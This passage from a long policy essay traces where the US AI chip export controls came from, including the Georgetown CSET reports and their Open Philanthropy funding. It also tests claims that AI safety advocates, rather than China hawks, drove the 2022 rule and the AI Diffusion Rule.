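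Anthropic stands to gain from the controls in at least two ways. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic also needs chips. It told BIS that shortages of chips and power equipment made it impossible to build data centers both in the United States and overseas at the pace companies wanted. Each chip kept in the United States eases the shortage for American buyers, including Anthropic. Karpf adds that the company was leading the AI race in September 2026 and preparing to go public.

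Anthropic's business interests do not all favor chip controls. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major investor in the company. Amodei still told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief in January 2026 that letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports. Microsoft also sells AI and competes with Chinese companies, but in early 2025 it took a different position on the controls from Anthropic, possibly because it rents out data centers around the world.

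Both profit and conviction would lead Anthropic to support the controls, so its support is a poor test of its sincerity. Its commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access is better evidence, because that has costs and could embarrass the company. But even a company that is sincere about the dangers of AI can overestimate how much a policy that benefits it would reduce those dangers.

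### Safety advocates and critics of the race

Some people who want to slow AI down think chip controls make that harder. They worry that a government that expects to lose a race will take more risks to catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in Amodei's position, which assumes that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Without that control, a lead over China would be worth much less.

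In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to limit the pace of AI if the agreement keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China's chip supply as an incentive for a deal that binds both sides. China has a reason to make concessions only if it can expect the controls to be eased in return.

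Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and Amodei does not offer to trade the chip controls for an agreement. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry initially responded to Amodei's September essay by calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted cooperation on pacing AI while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

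Still, the two governments have managed some cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei applauds the steps the White House took in September, during a state visit, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This counts against the claim that chip controls rule out any agreement, because many of the controls were still in force. But Washington had eased some of them in January, and a treaty to slow down would require much more of both sides than a hotline, which lets each keep its place in the race.

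Sastry and colleagues also point out that controls give a country a reason to build its own supply chain. If China built one, the controls would stop working against it, which would be a setback for hawks. It would be worse for people who hope to use chips for worldwide oversight, because a few companies would no longer control the supply. A registry of the world's chips would then depend on the cooperation of the Chinese government, which would have reason to resent the controls.

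### Whether the case needs a belief in catastrophe

The basic case for restricting chip sales to China has four premises: advanced AI adds to a country's power, the United States should want China to have less of that power, China needs foreign chips to get it, and restricting sales would do more good than harm.

The case based on rivalry with China requires only that AI be useful, for example in drones that coordinate or software that finds security holes. A person can believe in both and still think talk of human extinction is silly. Banks's argument on Bannon's podcast is of this kind, and it would apply equally well to jet engines.

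Whether China should have less power is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Wilkins objects that reducing China's power serves American dominance, and could hold that view while being terrified of AI. Xiao and Xiang criticize Amodei's plan for similar reasons, which don't require them to deny the danger.

Feith and Amodei agree that China depends on foreign chips, though only Amodei is known for warning that AI could escape human control. This is a claim about engineering, so evidence about Huawei's factories could prove them both wrong, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

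People disagree most about the benefits and drawbacks of chip controls, and their views on this don't depend simply on whether they fear AI. Banks defends controls without mentioning catastrophe, and Sacks opposed the AI Diffusion Rule even though he accepts that catastrophe is possible.

The case for the AI Diffusion Rule needs more than these four premises, because the rule also limited sales to countries such as Poland and India. It could add that chips leak to China through third countries, or that the largest AI clusters will matter so much that the United States should keep most of them at home. Feith comes close to the second premise when he calls computing power decisive, and Anthropic states it outright. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the underlying idea, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like human-level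 AI will win the whole contest.

That forecast is also common in the AI safety movement, because an AI system that could decide a war would be frightening whoever owned it. The movement could therefore have persuaded hawks that AI would soon be very powerful without persuading them that it might escape control. If so, the hawks got an important belief from people called doomers, but it is a belief about how fast the technology is improving, which anyone can check against what AI systems can do.

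Some demands to keep computing power at home come from people who do not want less of it. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the Trump administration to keep incentives for training the most advanced models in the United States when it replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. They wrote that American workers should build the country's leadership in AI, and warned against "outsourcing our core advantage". CNAS (2025) also supported keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while promoting sales of American computing power to partners elsewhere.

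The two cases differ most clearly on what would justify lifting the controls. A hawk would support lifting them if the Chinese government became less threatening, or if Chinese chips became so good that the controls no longer mattered. Someone who wants mainly to slow AI down might accept a verified agreement that limited both countries. Goldstein and Salib are willing to make this kind of bargain. Amodei, despite his warnings about AI, is closer to the hawks on this point.

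### Origin and merit

Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Even if an effective altruist had chosen BIS's threshold of 4,800 TPP, the H100 would be just as useful to the Chinese military.

The origin of the controls is better evidence of their purpose, which matters because officials have so much discretion over licenses. If BIS mainly wants to stop chips from reaching China, it should become more generous toward a friendly country that secures its data centers, but if it mainly wants to slow AI everywhere, better security will not change much. Foreign governments deciding whether to spend money to meet American security standards would want to know which aim BIS has.

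The text of a rule can help show whether officials wanted mainly to hold back China or mainly to slow AI, but only where the two aims would lead to different provisions. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two aims equally likely. A provision that is three times as likely under the second aim should change the odds to three to one in favor of that aim. A presumption of denial for China is about as likely under either aim, so it should not change the odds.

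Some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule are better evidence of what officials wanted. Doubling the cap for countries that gave security assurances makes sense if officials were worried about where chips might end up, but much less sense if they wanted fewer chips in use. The passage about "safety mitigations" is some evidence for the second aim, though officials with either aim might have included it.

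Knowing who wrote an ambiguous provision can help to interpret it, provided there is evidence of what that person wanted the rule to do. Memos, speeches and drafts from before the controls took effect are especially useful because the people who wrote them did not yet have to answer accusations of being doomers.

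## Where the October 2022 chip controls came from

Documents of this kind exist for the October 2022 controls, the foundation on which BIS later built the AI Diffusion Rule. They include think tank reports, a grant announcement and speeches by the officials responsible. People who say that the controls "originated" with the AI safety movement could mean several things, so it helps to ask four questions:

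1. Who first had the idea?
2. Who supplied the analysis and the staff?
3. Who paid for that work?
4. Who made the decision?

A foundation worried about AI might fund research on something the Trump administration was already doing, and a president might act on that research for reasons the foundation doesn't share.

### Controls before Biden

The United States has kept technology from its rivals since the start of the Cold War. A 1949 law created its first peacetime export controls (Phenomenal World, 2023), and that year the committee CoCom began coordinating what Western countries withheld from the Soviet bloc. The US was also restricting processors for Chinese computers before the Trump administration. According to Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in 2016 US controls stopped Intel from supplying chips for the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight.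 Its builders used Chinese processors instead, and it became the fastest computer in the world.

The first Trump administration went much further. Its 2017 National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In 2018 the administration briefly cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers, and Congress barred federal agencies from buying ZTE or Huawei equipment.

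In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, but the results were disappointing. The most detailed account of what followed is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told the magazine that the first Huawei controls were "a humbling experience". Suppliers said their goods were not US exports because they had never been shipped from the United States.

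The administration responded in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips, and TSMC complied. The Commerce Department also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List. It pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's license to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there.

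These measures supplied most of the tools the Biden administration would use. Chris McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on AI and later joined Biden's staff, told The Wire China that he and his colleagues knew of a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that "the Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". But the Trump controls mostly targeted individual companies, and BIS had not yet tried to keep the best AI chips from every buyer in China.

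Some in Congress already wanted broader restrictions. In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and a China hawk, introduced a bill to control technology transfers to China. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019), a paper by three AI governance researchers who studied the technology's risks, described the bill as one of Washington's less constructive steps.

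### The Georgetown center and its funder

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in early 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. The funder did not hide its role. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the grant on the foundation's own website in February. Open Philanthropy made two more grants to the center in 2021, of $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August:

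$55 million + $8 million + $38.92 million = $101.92 million

CSET put its total funding at just over $100 million after the last of these grants, so nearly all its early money apparently came from one donor. The $55 million is the relevant figure for the center's main reports on chip controls, because the last of them came out in January 2021, too early for the August 2021 grant to have paid for them.

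Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes the grant as part of its program on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to have better advice about accidents and "emergent effects", such as unintended arms races. It thought that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the risks much worse. It also worried that heavy regulation of AI might be premature, and that the center might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to the subject.

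This supports part of David Sacks's story about a network of effective altruists, since the money came from people worried about dangerous AI. But they said they worried that Washington cared too much about staying ahead, which makes them unlikely sponsors of a policy meant to keep China as far behind as possible. Someone with these fears might still want a large American lead if it left more time for caution, as Dario Amodei later argued. The grant page contains neither that argument nor any mention of export controls.

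The center's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Open Philanthropy chose to fund the center largely because of him. Of the seven other team members described on the grant page, one, Helen Toner, had worked for Open Philanthropy. Four had held government security posts, among them a former CIA analyst and a former Pentagon official who planned cyber operations. Even if the center was a front for effective altruism, as Sacks implied, many of its staff came from the national security establishment.

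### What the center recommended

Saif Khan, a researcher at CSET, wrote the reports that bear most directly on the 2022 rule. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) starts with lithography machines, because only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold the kinds that mattered. It argues that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all refused to supply China, its factories would eventually fall back to much older technology, and China would have to import its best chips.

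Khan warned that the policy would reduce equipment makers' sales, at least for a while, that these companies might move to countries without controls, and that China might retaliate.

The aim was to keep China dependent on American and allied chips, not to cut it off from them. Flynn, also writing for CSET, argued that if Washington restricted AI chips while China could still buy the machines to make them, China would build its own, as it had for the TaihuLight supercomputer. Flynn therefore called AI chips "not yet a promising target" and recommended controlling equipment first, with narrow limits on military users and harmful uses of the chips themselves.

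Khan (2021) turned this into a detailed plan in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. BIS already required licenses for much chipmaking equipment but usually granted them, so Khan recommended a presumption of denial for Chinese chip factories. If that worked, Khan argued, the United States and its allies should deny advanced chips to the Chinese military, other state bodies, supercomputing centers and human rights abusers, but let everyone else in China buy them for peaceful commercial purposes. Khan warned that broad limits on chip sales could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

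This position and Nvidia's both rest on the assumption that the United States is better off if China depends on American chips than if it makes its own. They differ on the machines and on how far Washington should use the leverage.

One page of the report does reflect AI safety concerns. In a box titled "An AI Governance Proposal", Khan suggested that exporters report who was buying AI chips and how many. Governments could then restrict buyers that developed AI "unsafely or unethically" in ways that might start a race to the bottom on safety. This box is the best place to look for a safety motive behind the controls, but the report's argument about weapons, surveillance and supply chains is much longer.

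### The recommendations and the rule

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, published its final report two months after Khan's. Chapter 14 of the NSCAI report recommended targeted export controls on key chipmaking equipment, so the commission and the center agreed on the central point. They were not fully independent, since Matheny was a member of the commission while he ran the center.

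The comparison with the October 2022 rule is mixed:

| Subject | Khan, January 2021 | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Logic chip factories covered | Preferably those at 28 or 16 nanometers and below | Those at 14 nanometers and below |
| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt, with conditions | Case-by-case review |
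| Parts for making equipment | Control key inputs to lithography machines | Control parts for a range of machines |
| Help with running equipment | Control technical data, to prevent repairs | License for Americans who support advanced factories |
| AI chips | Sell to civilian buyers, refuse military and other state users | Presumption of denial for all of China |
| Chips made abroad | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly | Use it for AI chips and supercomputers |
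| Allies | Act together | Act first, keep negotiating |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No control |
| Unsafe AI developers | Monitor chip sales, restrict if needed | No equivalent |

The equipment controls closely resemble an option Khan had analyzed. Chip generations are labeled in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. A 28-nanometer cutoff would have put $7.5 billion of equipment sales to China at risk in 2021, by his projection, and left China making chips 13 times as costly to use as the best available. A 16-nanometer cutoff would have put only $1.1 billion at risk, but China could still have made chips only five times as costly to use as the best. BIS chose roughly the 16-nanometer cutoff, which was much easier on American companies.

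The two also agree on how to win over allies. Khan argued that by restricting its own equipment makers, the United States would show "skin in the game" and encourage the Netherlands and Japan to follow. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), held three weeks after the rule came out, the head of BIS gave the same reasoning for why Washington had gone first, and used the same phrase. The shared wording means little, because the phrase is common and Estevez said he kept hearing it from others.

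The United States departed only partly from Khan's advice by acting before its allies. He opposed unilateral controls on items that foreign companies could also supply, and Estevez said that only American companies made the dozen or so tools on the new list. Foreign rivals might eventually develop them, but Estevez expected a deal with the allies before then. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow.

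The rule's restrictions on AI chips went against Khan's published advice, which was to let Chinese internet companies keep buying them. BIS stopped those sales almost entirely, surprising analysts who had expected something milder. The safety-funded think tank had therefore advised against the part of the rule that Nvidia has most reason to resent.

Khan and his colleagues may have changed their minds after they entered government. Their main objection to chip controls was that China would respond by making its own chips, and simultaneous controls on equipment made that harder. But the equipment controls did not address Khan's other objection, that a broad ban would hurt American chip companies. Alternatively, other officials may have wanted a stricter policy. They had a practical reason to, because American inspectors cannot easily find out who uses a chip once it is in China. On the same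 day as the chip controls, BIS also made it possible for a company to be put on the Entity List if its government blocked an inspection for 60 days.

The rule did not include the safety proposal in Khan's box. BIS did not ask exporters to report what their other customers were doing with AI chips. No matter how careful or reckless they were, companies in most of the world could still buy as many H100s as they could afford, while laboratories in Beijing could not buy any.

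### From Georgetown to the White House

By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and other colleagues had left CSET for the Biden administration. They worked at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. McGuire joined from the commission. According to The Wire China, the group had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and soon turned its ideas into a plan.

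Sacks's claim that these people had a hidden aim depends on what each of them believed, and there is much more evidence of that for some than for others.

Matheny has the clearest connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy described him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. He had spent years in global health, and The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* lists Oxford University and a biosecurity center among his former employers. Open Philanthropy was also impressed by his standing with defense and intelligence leaders, which it had checked with them privately. He could be described equally well as a safety advocate or a security official.

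Khan wrote in his reports that allied control of chips would help to ensure that countries develop AI "safely and ethically", and he listed arms races among the dangers of China being able to make its own chips. In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), he and Alexander Mann promised more research on using the American advantage to ensure beneficial AI. But he also recommended using export controls only against risks to security and human rights, not "for purely economic objectives", and none of these views amounts to wanting AI to stop.

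Buchanan was a scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft and a member of the center's founding team. According to The Wire China, he, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports urging allied controls on the flow of chips and equipment to China. His earlier academic work gives little evidence either way about whether he feared losing control of AI.

Chhabra matters most because several former officials told the magazine that he was a key architect of the policy and won the cooperation of four departments. A former Commerce official said he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". He had co-written a paper at CSET on working with allies on AI, and in office he talked about competition with China. Sacks's evidence against him was that he later took a job at Anthropic.

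A week before the rule came out, Chhabra publicly described the administration's two tests for deciding what to restrict, according to Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a transcript of the event. He saw no sense in controlling a technology that China could copy quickly or that another country's companies would sell instead. Chipmaking equipment passed the first test because the machines were so hard to reproduce, and diplomacy could help with the second. Khan and Flynn had used the same two tests. Both concern whether a control will work, so someone who wanted to slow AI everywhere would need them as much as a China hawk would. Chhabra's stated goal is better evidence of motive. He wanted the United States to extend its "absolute advantage", which would be an odd goal for someone opposed to AI.

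### The drafting and the decision

President Biden approved the controls by early 2022, after about a year of work. Former officials told The Wire China that he urged them to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow, but four people recalled his instruction to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China.

The plan began with equipment. The magazine credits the group with the restrictions on AI chips, which it describes as a critical extension of the plan, but does not say who proposed them. The rule departs furthest from the published reports in these restrictions, which relied on the foreign direct product rule. Farrell and Newman, in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, cite Kevin Wolf, who ran the export control system under Obama, for the point that US controls now reached every such chip "on the planet".

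At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Jake Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States should not use against Russia the export controls it was planning for China. It did so in February 2022, months before the China rule came out. The plan for China had shaped the policy on Russia, and that policy's apparent success then gave Sullivan an argument for going ahead with the plan.

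Two events in 2022 made the work more urgent. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. In August, China sent warships and almost 200 aircraft toward Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official said the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly, though they did not cause the controls. Also in August, BIS privately told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

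On September 16 Sullivan gave the speech that people now quote most often to explain the policy. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where it "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He said that controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could not only prevent harm but also hurt an adversary and weaken it on the battlefield.

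In the speech, Sullivan called American leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative. He included AI under computing and did not mention accidents or AI systems that escape control. His wish for the largest possible lead is close to the preoccupation with superiority that Open Philanthropy had complained about when it founded CSET.

In the same speech, Sullivan praised the CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. Khan had asked for incentives and research money of this kind, and NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) had said that controls should not "supplant investment and innovation". An administration that wanted less AI in the world would be very unlikely to pay companies to make more advanced chips at home.

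Alan Estevez, who issued the rule as head of BIS, had spent most of his 36-year career at the Pentagon, where he had been the second most senior weapons buyer. He told CNAS that the controls were "purely about national security" and listed uses that concerned him, such as precision-guided weapons, radar evasion and AI for suppressing the Chinese population. When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether he weighed the harm to China's civilian economy, Estevez replied that it could be a consideration but that security would override it.

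Officials were unlikely to announce that they were restricting China's chips out of fear of a rogue AI, so their public statements are only moderate evidence of what they believed. The private remarks are somewhat better evidence. Biden's remarks about scalpels and jugulars concerned China and were not meant for the press. But they reached the press in September 2025, after Sacks had made his accusations, and they came from former officials who had reason to present the policy as hawkish.

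When officials revised the rule in 2023, they spent months debating which chips Nvidia could still sell to China, a familiar dispute between trade and security. Commerce proposed allowing a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and the three other departments refused, according to The Wire China.

### Answers to the four questions

The idea of using chips against China came from the government, and much of it from the first Trump administration. The Huawei rule, the SMIC listing and the pressure on the Dutch are all on record and are strong evidence for this, and the Dutch decision came in the same year as Khan's first report. Lawfare also describes the October 2022 rule as a continuation of policy toward ZTE, Huawei and SMIC. CSET made an early and unusually thorough case for refusing equipment to Chinese factories in general. Nobody has shown who first proposed refusing AI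 chips to the whole country, so confident claims from either side go beyond the evidence.

CSET and the commission supplied much of the analysis, and CSET supplied a good part of the staff. Allen called them the two most influential institutions outside government on this subject, and nobody disputes that Khan, Chhabra and the others moved from CSET into government. The effect of the reports is less clear. Anyone who studied the supply chain would have noticed ASML's importance, and the Trump administration already had. Without CSET, Washington would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, though perhaps later and with more mistakes.

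The best-supported part of the charge is that Open Philanthropy funded the center's work, which the foundation's own records prove. But Congress set up the commission, which reached a similar conclusion about equipment, and the staff who wrote the rule worked for the government by then. The foundation hoped that funding expertise would make officials more careful about AI. Whether it did is debatable, since those experts helped start the kind of technological contest the foundation had warned about.

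There is also strong evidence that Biden made the decision, with Sullivan's backing and the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments. The evidence about motive is less direct, but nearly all of it points to competition with China. Staff can steer a president by choosing which options he sees, so Matheny or Khan might have favored the controls partly for safety reasons without saying so. They would not have needed to deceive anyone, though, because Biden and Sullivan already wanted to beat China and the controls were a plan for doing that.

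## Who shaped the AI Diffusion Rule

Former officials have described the making of the 2022 controls in detail but have said much less about the AI Diffusion Rule, so it is harder to establish who had the idea, who did the work, who paid for it and who decided. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that officials "spent a year talking about the AI diffusion rule". They therefore probably started around the beginning of 2024, while dealing with the consequences of their previous rule.

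### From the G42 deal to a worldwide rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the AI Diffusion Rule to October 2023, when BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, and other countries. Officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips from foreign cloud services or building data centers abroad through shell companies. The license requirement let Washington set conditions, and the Emirati company G42 got access to Nvidia chips only after it gave up its Chinese hardware and investments and partnered with Microsoft.

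Microsoft and the administration both thought the G42 deal had drawn the UAE away from China. But it took months to negotiate, and officials did not want to repeat that country by country. Much of the AI Diffusion Rule was this commercial deal rewritten as standard terms. Foreign operators that wanted large numbers of chips had to meet American security standards and give up advanced Chinese hardware, while the big American cloud companies acted as gatekeepers in most of the world.

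Smuggling through third countries was another reason, and McGuire said the solution was mostly to require licenses for many of those countries. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (December 2024) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration was considering worldwide caps, with a particular focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. This focus fits a policy against smuggling, but it is weak evidence of motive, because someone who simply wanted fewer large data centers abroad might also have started with the regions planning to build them.

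During that year officials also debated whether China would supply the customers that Washington turned away. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they saw no evidence that China could export many AI chips in the near future, since it was still smuggling in chips for its own use. They judged the risk to be small. David Sacks later argued that the rule would drive countries toward China, so the officials who wrote it must have had some other aim. The officials may have been wrong about how long China's shortage would last, but a forecasting error would not be a sign of a hidden motive.

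Officials proposed the caps partly because of the problems with licensing and smuggling, but they also wanted the largest AI clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries because they thought AI might become the central strategic technology of the coming years. Many people in the AI safety movement shared that forecast. The 2024 paper on compute governance by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, published during the year of discussions, listed an international registry of chips as one option. The rule required approved operators to report their chip inventory twice a year, which would have given BIS part of such a registry. But an agency trying to catch smugglers would want the same reports.

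### The officials involved

Journalists often describe Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, as the architect of the chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) repeats Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict exports. But the article treats the 2022 controls and the AI Diffusion Rule as a single policy, and Buchanan's well-documented role in the 2022 controls is not good evidence of his role in the rule.

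Buchanan was well placed to influence the rule, since in December 2024 he was leading AI policy from the office of the White House chief of staff, according to a transcript from CSIS (2024). He also defended the rule after leaving office, telling a symposium in April 2025 that because the United States and its allies had such an advantage in computing power, "we should be careful where we send this" (quoted in Combs, 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). He plainly supported the rule, but we can't infer from this how much of it he wrote.

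Saif Khan, who had written the Georgetown center's main reports on chip controls, moved from the National Security Council to the Commerce Department, where he was the secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to the Institute for Progress' *Saif Khan*. He is the clearest link between the Georgetown center and the department that issued the rule. His reports had warned against broad limits on chip sales, so if he helped design the caps, he had changed his mind.

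Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had doubts about export controls. She told *The Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold back China was "a fool's errand". Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under her, defended her in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* the day after the rule came out. He said she had meant that investment in American chipmaking was critical, and that nobody argued harder than she did for giving BIS more resources. He also recalled spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with Raimondo and Jake Sullivan discussing a single parameter in an export rule. He did not say which rule, but the story shows how closely senior officials followed this work.

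Carnegie describes a long and sometimes contentious process among the departments that filled the rule with compromises and exceptions. Grant, in *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*, called the process rushed. Both could be right, since officials might have argued for a year and then hurried to finish before Biden left office. Estevez said he issued several rules in those last weeks because a new team could lose months learning how to get things done.

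### What they hoped to gain

Three of the White House officials who worked on chips have explained their reasons at length, mostly for the controls as a whole. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, acknowledged in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. But he said the easiest reason for people to understand was that computers with these chips model nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons modeling used too few chips for the controls to affect it much.

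This somewhat supports the suspicion that officials had reasons they did not emphasize. But Chhabra's reason was that AI could become very powerful and China would use it against the United States. He did not say he feared losing control of AI. He also wanted American technology to be "prevalent and even dominant" in as large a group of trusted countries as possible, a goal that Nvidia shares.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that everything in the public explanation was true and that the controls made sense without assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) was coming. He described his position on the controls as "always maximalist" and said he would have liked to do even more, even faster.

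McGuire came closer to the safety argument. He told Schneider that the United States needs a large lead over China because it will take time to work out how to regulate AI at home, and he called this one of the main points behind "all the controls". Dario Amodei makes the same argument. McGuire's remarks are the best first-hand evidence that somebody involved in the rule hoped it would help make AI safer.

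The remark is limited evidence because McGuire made it in June 2026, after new models had alarmed Washington, and he may have given the argument more weight in hindsight. The argument also depends on the controls holding China back, so it does not fit Sacks's theory that the concern about China was a disguise. Buchanan agreed that the controls gave the United States more time, but he wanted to use it to get AI into the military and the intelligence agencies. He feared that the United States would invent the technology and a rival would learn to use it first, as Germany had done with the tank.

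### Politico's 2023 investigations

*Politico* was reporting on the movement's influence in Washington before work on the rule began. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes its October 2023 investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had one. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI.

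The critics in that investigation feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies right away, which was almost the opposite of Nvidia's complaint. Senator Ted Cruz later combined the two complaints when he wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were using such fellows to advance an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government.

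In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the government, had played an important part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, an AI researcher told *Politico* that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation". DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organization exists to research important topics and share what it learns.

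These investigations showed that Open Philanthropy's money had helped people get close to policymakers. But the reporting dealt mainly with legislation and the executive order, and came out before the year of discussions about the AI Diffusion Rule.

### RAND, CNAS and Horizon

RAND's chief executive was Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown center. He had left the White House in June 2022, long before work on the rule began. Liberty Nation reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15 million, apparently in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had "informed new export controls".

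The timing suggests that he meant the October 2023 controls, which led to the licensing problem in the Gulf. If he was right, an organization that received Open Philanthropy money had influenced the step before the AI Diffusion Rule. But he did not identify a report or a provision in the quoted remark, and the head of a research organization has reason to tell his staff that their work matters.

Lennart Heim, a lead author of the compute governance paper, is the RAND researcher most closely associated with the AI Diffusion Rule. He discussed the rule on a Lawfare podcast with Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) after BIS had released it, so that discussion cannot have shaped the text. Officials could have read Heim's earlier work or asked him for advice, but showing that would require separate evidence.

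CNAS's positions also only partly matched the rule. In October 2023, its *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* criticized the existing chip controls as too blunt because they covered every buyer in China, even for harmless commercial uses. It warned that such broad limits could damage American companies' dominance and so weaken "a key lever for AI governance". The administration made American cloud companies central to the AI Diffusion Rule, but it extended chip licensing to the whole world instead of narrowing it. CNAS endorsed the rule's main aims in April 2025, three months after its release.

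The most direct link to BIS is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government. One Horizon fellow worked at BIS, where he studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started, and Good Ventures, another organization run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Two of its senior staff had worked at the Georgetown center, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board.

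That concern appears in the AI Diffusion Rule's passages on weapons of mass destruction. But BIS relied in those passages on assessments by other parts of the government, so it did not need a fellow to raise the subject. Horizon's description of his work also mentions research but not drafting.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their views and lets their host offices direct their work. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are skeptical of export controls or of effective altruism. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republicans, had a fellow on his staff before he introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks had his own well-known reasons for wanting to keep chips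 from China, whether or not the fellow helped.

### The weights and the caps

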